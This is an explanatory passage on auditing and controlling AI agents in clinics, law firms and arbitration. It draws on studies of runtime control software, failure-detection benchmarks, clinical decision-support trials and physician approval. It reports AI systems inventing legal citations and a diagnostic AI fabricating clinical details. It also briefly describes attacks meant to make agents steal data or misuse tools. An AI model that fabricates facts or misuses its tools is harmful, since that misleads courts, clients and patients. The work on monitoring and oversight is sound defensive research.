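Sanctions fall on the lawyer and do not restore what a client has lost. In the first well-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 for a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. English courts have since threatened heavier penalties. The Law Gazette reported that in 2025 a High Court judge sent his judgment on five fake citations to the lawyers' regulators, after one of the lawyers had called the citations "cosmetic errors". That June, another judge warned that misuse of AI could lead to contempt proceedings or a police referral. Ten months after that warning, the prosecutor in *LYC* relied on the nonexistent case. Penalties may still have deterred other lawyers, but the fall in Charlotin's figures can't prove it, because better models could also explain the fall.

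Insurance works best when a client has lost only money. Even then, the client usually has to prove that she would have won the original case without the lawyer's error, which can mean arguing that case again within the new one. Solicitors in England must carry insurance, but Oregon and Idaho are the only US states that generally require lawyers to have it. In many states, a convicted person must get the conviction overturned before suing the defence lawyer. People harmed by a judge's faulty order normally cannot sue the judge.

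## What has to stand beside the audit?

Appeals, sanctions and insurance can't repair every error an agent makes, so a clinic or law firm also has to stop some errors before they take effect. It can inspect the agent before using it, control it while it runs, and examine its decisions afterwards. Nian and colleagues argue that it needs all three, because each provides information the others can't.

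### What each stage can reveal

Before deployment, an inspector can read the agent's code and settings. For an agent that looks up customer records and sends emails, the inspector might find that the email tool keeps no log, or that nobody can approve a records query. But the inspector can't know what the agent will do with a particular customer's data.

Control software can examine each action as the agent requests it, and stop it. The software can also write a protected record of the request, the rule it applied and the outcome. Nian and colleagues therefore treat control as a source of audit evidence, not as an alternative to an audit. The software can monitor only the system it runs on, so it may miss the chain of delegations that led to a request.

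An auditor working afterwards can combine records from several systems, but can't add a field that nobody recorded.

In the lisinopril case, an inspector could have noticed that the agent never consults the pharmacy's dispensing records. Control software could have held the order until someone supplied a potassium result. An auditor could establish that the patient was also taking spironolactone, but only after she had taken both drugs.

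Nian and colleagues support the argument with a separate study of each stage, so they don't show how much harm the three stages prevent together. Their evidence on the first stage is a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 44% of them critical. Most concerned tools that don't check what the model sends them. The findings don't directly measure whether anyone could audit the agents, but later review would be a poor safeguard for an ordering tool that accepts any drug and dose.

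### How detectable are failures at each stage?

In *CatchBench*, Zhao and colleagues tested methods for finding problems from the evidence available before, during and after a run.

The task was to spot unneeded permissions in 1,187 agent configurations before a run. The score, F1, combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of unneeded permissions found. Flagging every permission scored 0.601, and the best method, a language model, scored 0.695. One of the six data sources always listed the needed tool first, so a rule that flagged everything after the first item scored a perfect 1.0 there without reading the tools' names. A vendor's high score for a configuration scanner could have a similar cause.

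Zhao and colleagues tested methods for predicting failure during a run from part of the trace. They measured the chance that a method would rate a failed run as riskier than a successful one, where guessing gives 0.5. On 660 runs by customer-service agents, no method reached 0.70 at any point, even with the complete trace. On 376 coding runs, one method reached 0.742 after the first quarter of the run. But a model that used only the size of the trace reached 0.794, because failed runs tended to be shorter. This wouldn't work for live monitoring, because no one can tell when a quarter of a run is over until the run ends.

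In 45% to 50% of the 126 failed runs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 correctly identified afterward which step had caused the failure.

These scores don't show which stage is best, because the questions and data differ. The customer-service result is probably the most relevant to the renewal agent, which also questions a person, looks up records and acts under a policy. That result suggests a general alarm for runs that seem to be going wrong would be a weak reason to stop an order. A clinic can expect more from fixed rules about particular acts.

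### Rules that block or escalate

Aegis, the program that checks each tool call before it runs, can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person. Nian and colleagues report that it blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, including attempts to steal data and use tools without permission. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. If a renewal takes four calls and the false alarms are independent, about 5% of renewals would be interrupted needlessly, or about 47 a day at a clinic that handles 1,000 renewals daily. With only 48 attacks tested, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 6% by the 3/n rule.

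A security rule would let a mistaken renewal through, however, because the agent has permission to send the order and the drug and dose are valid. The clinic needs clinical rules too. A rule against combining lisinopril with spironolactone would not have stopped this order, because the list didn't include spironolactone. But a rule can also respond to missing information. A rule to hold any lisinopril renewal without a potassium result from the past year would have stopped the order, even though nobody at the clinic knew about the second drug.

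Under such a rule, if a fifth of patients on lisinopril have no recent test result, a fifth of lisinopril renewals will have to wait for a person to review them. Refusing a renewal can also harm the patient, especially with a drug such as the blood thinner apixaban. The rule should therefore pass the case to someone who must answer before the patient runs out of the drug, rather than simply refuse the renewal.

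In legal work, a program could refuse to file a brief until it has found every cited case in a database. This check would have caught the invented cases in Nebraska. It would miss real cases cited for claims they don't support, so a lawyer still has to read the sources.

### A warning at the moment of decision

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses an AI tool that checks clinicians' work during the visit. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. As the officer fills in the record, a language model (GPT-4o in the studies) reviews the entry. It returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, or red for a warning the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer still makes every decision.

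In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda had randomly given half of its clinicians the tool. Physicians who didn't know which group a visit belonged to rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and helped analyze the results.

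The timing of the warning mattered. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the record. It also had to relax some thresholds, because the tool was issuing so many red warnings about incomplete histories that clinicians might have begun to ignore them.

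Even so, many clinicians ignored the warnings at first. In the opening weeks, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as in the other group, where the tool ran but showed clinicians nothing. Managers then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the share fell to 20%. The reduction in treatment errors was only 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards.

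A randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics then measured patient outcomes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,691 patients enrolled between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool. However, the plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, which rules out a large benefit but not a small one.

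Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red warnings. The experts considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases, the experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so the tool might have helped more alongside the kind of coaching Penda had used earlier.

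Other explanations could also reconcile the two studies. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, which leaves little room for improvement within 14 days. Better notes can also look like better care to someone who reads only the notes. A clinic could test for this by copying the design of *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), a study at two clinics in Nigeria. Physicians there examined the same patients and judged the plans made with and without AI feedback, without knowing which was which. Laboratory tests provided a further check.

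Short trials can also miss rare but important benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda clinician, Njeri, who heard an unusual heart sound in an infant and credits the tool with making sure she didn't miss it. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. One case can't show how often the tool helps, but catching the defect is worth far more than a correct audit a year later.

### Approval before the patient receives advice

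A stricter design lets no diagnosis or treatment advice reach the patient until a physician has approved it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. g-AMIE may ask questions but not offer a diagnosis or treatment, and a second agent checks each reply for such advice before the patient receives it. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads both next to the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

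Actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. An early-career physician and a nurse practitioner or physician assistant also handled each scenario, under the same restrictions as g-AMIE. The 20 supervising physicians didn't know who had conducted the interview. They accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. Reviewing a case took about 60% of the time physicians needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. Independent physicians rated g-AMIE's final results higher than those of either group of clinicians. The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, so the comparison probably understates their ability.

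The results for the approval itself are less encouraging. The supervisors' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. The independent physicians fully approved of the supervisors' decisions in only half of the scenarios. When they withheld full approval, it was mostly because they thought the notes needed different edits. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have judged the notes by different standards. The supervisors did reliably correct details that g-AMIE had made up, and they often added a missing test or a more urgent referral.

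The study can't show how many dangerous errors a supervisor would catch, because nobody planted errors to test this. It does suggest that a physician's approval adds less when the draft is already good, and that a clinic should measure what its reviewers contribute instead of assuming it.

### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a private organisation that administers disputes outside the courts, applied a similar design to law in November 2025. Its AI arbitrator handles construction disputes in which the parties agree to a decision based only on documents. The system summarises the claims and evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, can change it, and issues the final decision.

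Human review matters more in arbitration than in court, because the losing side has almost no right to appeal. Under US federal law, the losing party has three months to ask a judge to set aside an award. The judge can do so for reasons such as fraud, evident bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers, but not for an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law. An audit that finds a misread contract clause would therefore probably change nothing for the parties.

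The association has promoted the system largely on speed and cost, which would not show whether the arbitrator catches the system's mistakes. Better evidence would be how often arbitrators change the outcome, and how often a second arbitrator, working from the documents without the draft, reaches the same result. Because the system is limited to document-only cases, the arbitrator can check everything it used, and nobody has to judge a witness.

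### Widening autonomy in stages

An organisation can begin with close supervision and relax it as evidence accumulates. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, took a related Google system from actors to real patients in this way. At a Boston clinic, 100 patients chatted with the system before an urgent-care appointment, and this time it could mention possible diagnoses. A physician watched every conversation live and had to interrupt it for any of four reasons:

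- a risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress caused by the conversation
- a potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

No conversation had to be stopped. The supervising physician then corrected any errors with the patient, who still received care from a clinician. Eight weeks later, the system's list of possible diagnoses turned out to have included the final one in 90% of cases.

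Supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations. By the 3/n rule, this puts the rate of conversations that need stopping at no more than about 3%, assuming the supervisors recognised every reason to intervene. The study also excluded emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health complaints, so it provides little evidence about them. Having one physician supervise each conversation saves no labour, but that is acceptable in a first stage.

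Besides those four criteria for ending a conversation, a clinic needs a rule for ending a stage. Utah's renewal pilot sets the number of cases required to move forward, and a stopping rule would set the number of errors that sends the agent back. Suppose a clinic reviews 250 renewals and goes back to approving renewals in advance if it finds three or more serious errors. If the agent makes a serious error in 0.2% of renewals, the rule would stop it only about 1% of the time. If the rate is 2%, the rule would stop it 88% of the time, but only 58% of the time if reviewers recognise just 60% of the errors. The clinic should therefore account for its reviewers' catch rate when choosing the threshold.

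The clinic should write the rule down before the first patient, because afterwards people who want the project to continue can usually find a reason not to count the third error.

### Limiting agents to acts that someone can undo

Many acts are reversible only for a while. A clinic can cancel a prescription until the pharmacy dispenses it, and can still warn the patient until she takes it. Holding orders for a few hours would extend that period, but the delay helps only if someone uses it, for example to compare the order with the pharmacy's dispensing records. A 30-day supply also exposes the patient to a mistake for less time than a 90-day supply.

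A law firm can divide permissions in the same way. It could let its agent prepare a filing but not submit it, add deadlines to the calendar but not delete them, and draft an email to the other side but not send it. Control software can enforce these limits without evaluating the agent's reasoning.

But even a draft can do harm. The English prosecutor's false citation was in an internal document, but it supported a decision to keep prosecuting a child. The firm should check any draft that people act on as carefully as it checks a filing.

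### Reporting incidents and telling the people affected

Some errors will get past every check. At Penda, any staff member can report a case in which a patient was harmed or nearly harmed, and a quality team reviews it. Because the tool also ran silently for clinicians who couldn't see its warnings, the team could check whether a warning would have prevented the harm. Korom and colleagues found no report in which the tool's advice had actively caused harm. Such reports matter because trials are a poor way to find rare injuries. Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

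When the clinic discovers that its medication lists omit other clinics' prescriptions, it should find and contact every patient whose prescription the agent renewed using those lists. An internal incident report doesn't help a patient who is still taking both drugs. Some of these patients could still have a blood test before anything goes wrong. A client who learns of a missed appeal deadline soon enough can still ask the judge for more time.

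Both professions already have duties to disclose mistakes. English law requires healthcare providers to tell patients about unintended incidents that cause harm above a certain level, and to apologise. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 481 (2018) says that a lawyer must tell a current client about a material error, but it doesn't extend this duty to former clients. These duties apply whether a person or an agent made the mistake, but no one can fulfil them until someone discovers the mistake, so they depend on the records and reviews that an audit requires.

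### Does approval become a formality?

Professionals who approve an agent's work all day may stop reading it. Reviewers tend to defer to AI output, and Penda's clinicians often clicked past warnings that experts considered sound.

If a careful review takes two minutes, reviewing 1,000 renewals a day would also take 33 hours of a physician's time daily. A clinic that allows eight hours a day gives each renewal 29 seconds, so an auditor would learn little from its approvals.

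One reply is to require approval only for decisions that are risky or hard to undo. If rules send only 100 of the 1,000 renewals to the physician, the same eight hours allow almost five minutes each. This is a good answer to the shortage of time, but it depends on the rules selecting the right renewals. The lisinopril renewal looked safe, so a rule based on the agent's own estimate of risk would have let it through, while one based on the drug and on missing test results would have sent it to the physician. The clinic would still need to review a random sample of the remaining renewals.

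Giving reviewers more time doesn't stop them from deferring to the agent either. If they catch few of the errors that a clinic plants to test them, the clinic shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard.

A formal approval can also shift blame onto someone who had no real chance to prevent the error. The American Medical Association (AMA), the main US doctors' organisation, has proposed a framework for clinical AI liability that calls for clear accountability. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* describes related policies, under which tools that support a decision should give physicians enough information to judge the advice. This may include the data sources and the strength of the medical evidence. The AMA also plans to work with regulators and developers on standards for tracing advice to its evidence.

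This information would help an auditor only if the clinic saved it in the form the doctor saw. To assign responsibility fairly, the auditor would also need to know whether the doctor could refuse without penalty. If the auditor has only a signature, the doctor is the easiest person to blame, even if the vendor or the clinic was better able to prevent the harm.

### Matching the checks to the decision

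The table shows one way a clinic, law firm or arbitration body could combine these safeguards. The checks are stricter where an error would be more harmful or harder to undo.

| Decision | Before the agent goes into use | During the run, before the act | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renew cetirizine, an allergy drug | Test on past cases; give no permission to change the dose | Automatic rules on identity, dose and allergies | Monthly random sample |
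| Renew lisinopril | Confirm that the agent can obtain dispensing records and blood tests | Hold for a physician if either is missing or the potassium is high | Larger random sample; search for similar cases after any error |
| Renew or refuse apixaban, a blood thinner | Give no permission to renew or refuse alone | Physician decides before the patient runs out | Prompt review of every decision; immediate contact with anyone affected |
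| Research a legal question for internal use | Test on questions with known answers | Automatic check that each source exists | Sample for misgrounded citations |
| File a brief in court | Give no permission to file | Lawyer reads every cited source and approves the filing | Keep drafts and searches; correct errors with the court at once |
| Change a court deadline | Allow additions but not deletions | Lawyer calculates the date independently | Compare the calendar with the court's docket while a late appeal is still possible |
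| Send confidential material outside the firm | Give no direct access to outgoing mail | Lawyer checks the recipient, text and attachments | Tell the client and demand the material back if it went astray |
| Issue an arbitration award | Obtain the parties' consent; test on decided cases | Arbitrator reads the documents and forms a view before seeing the draft | Record what the arbitrator changed; expect little help from the courts |
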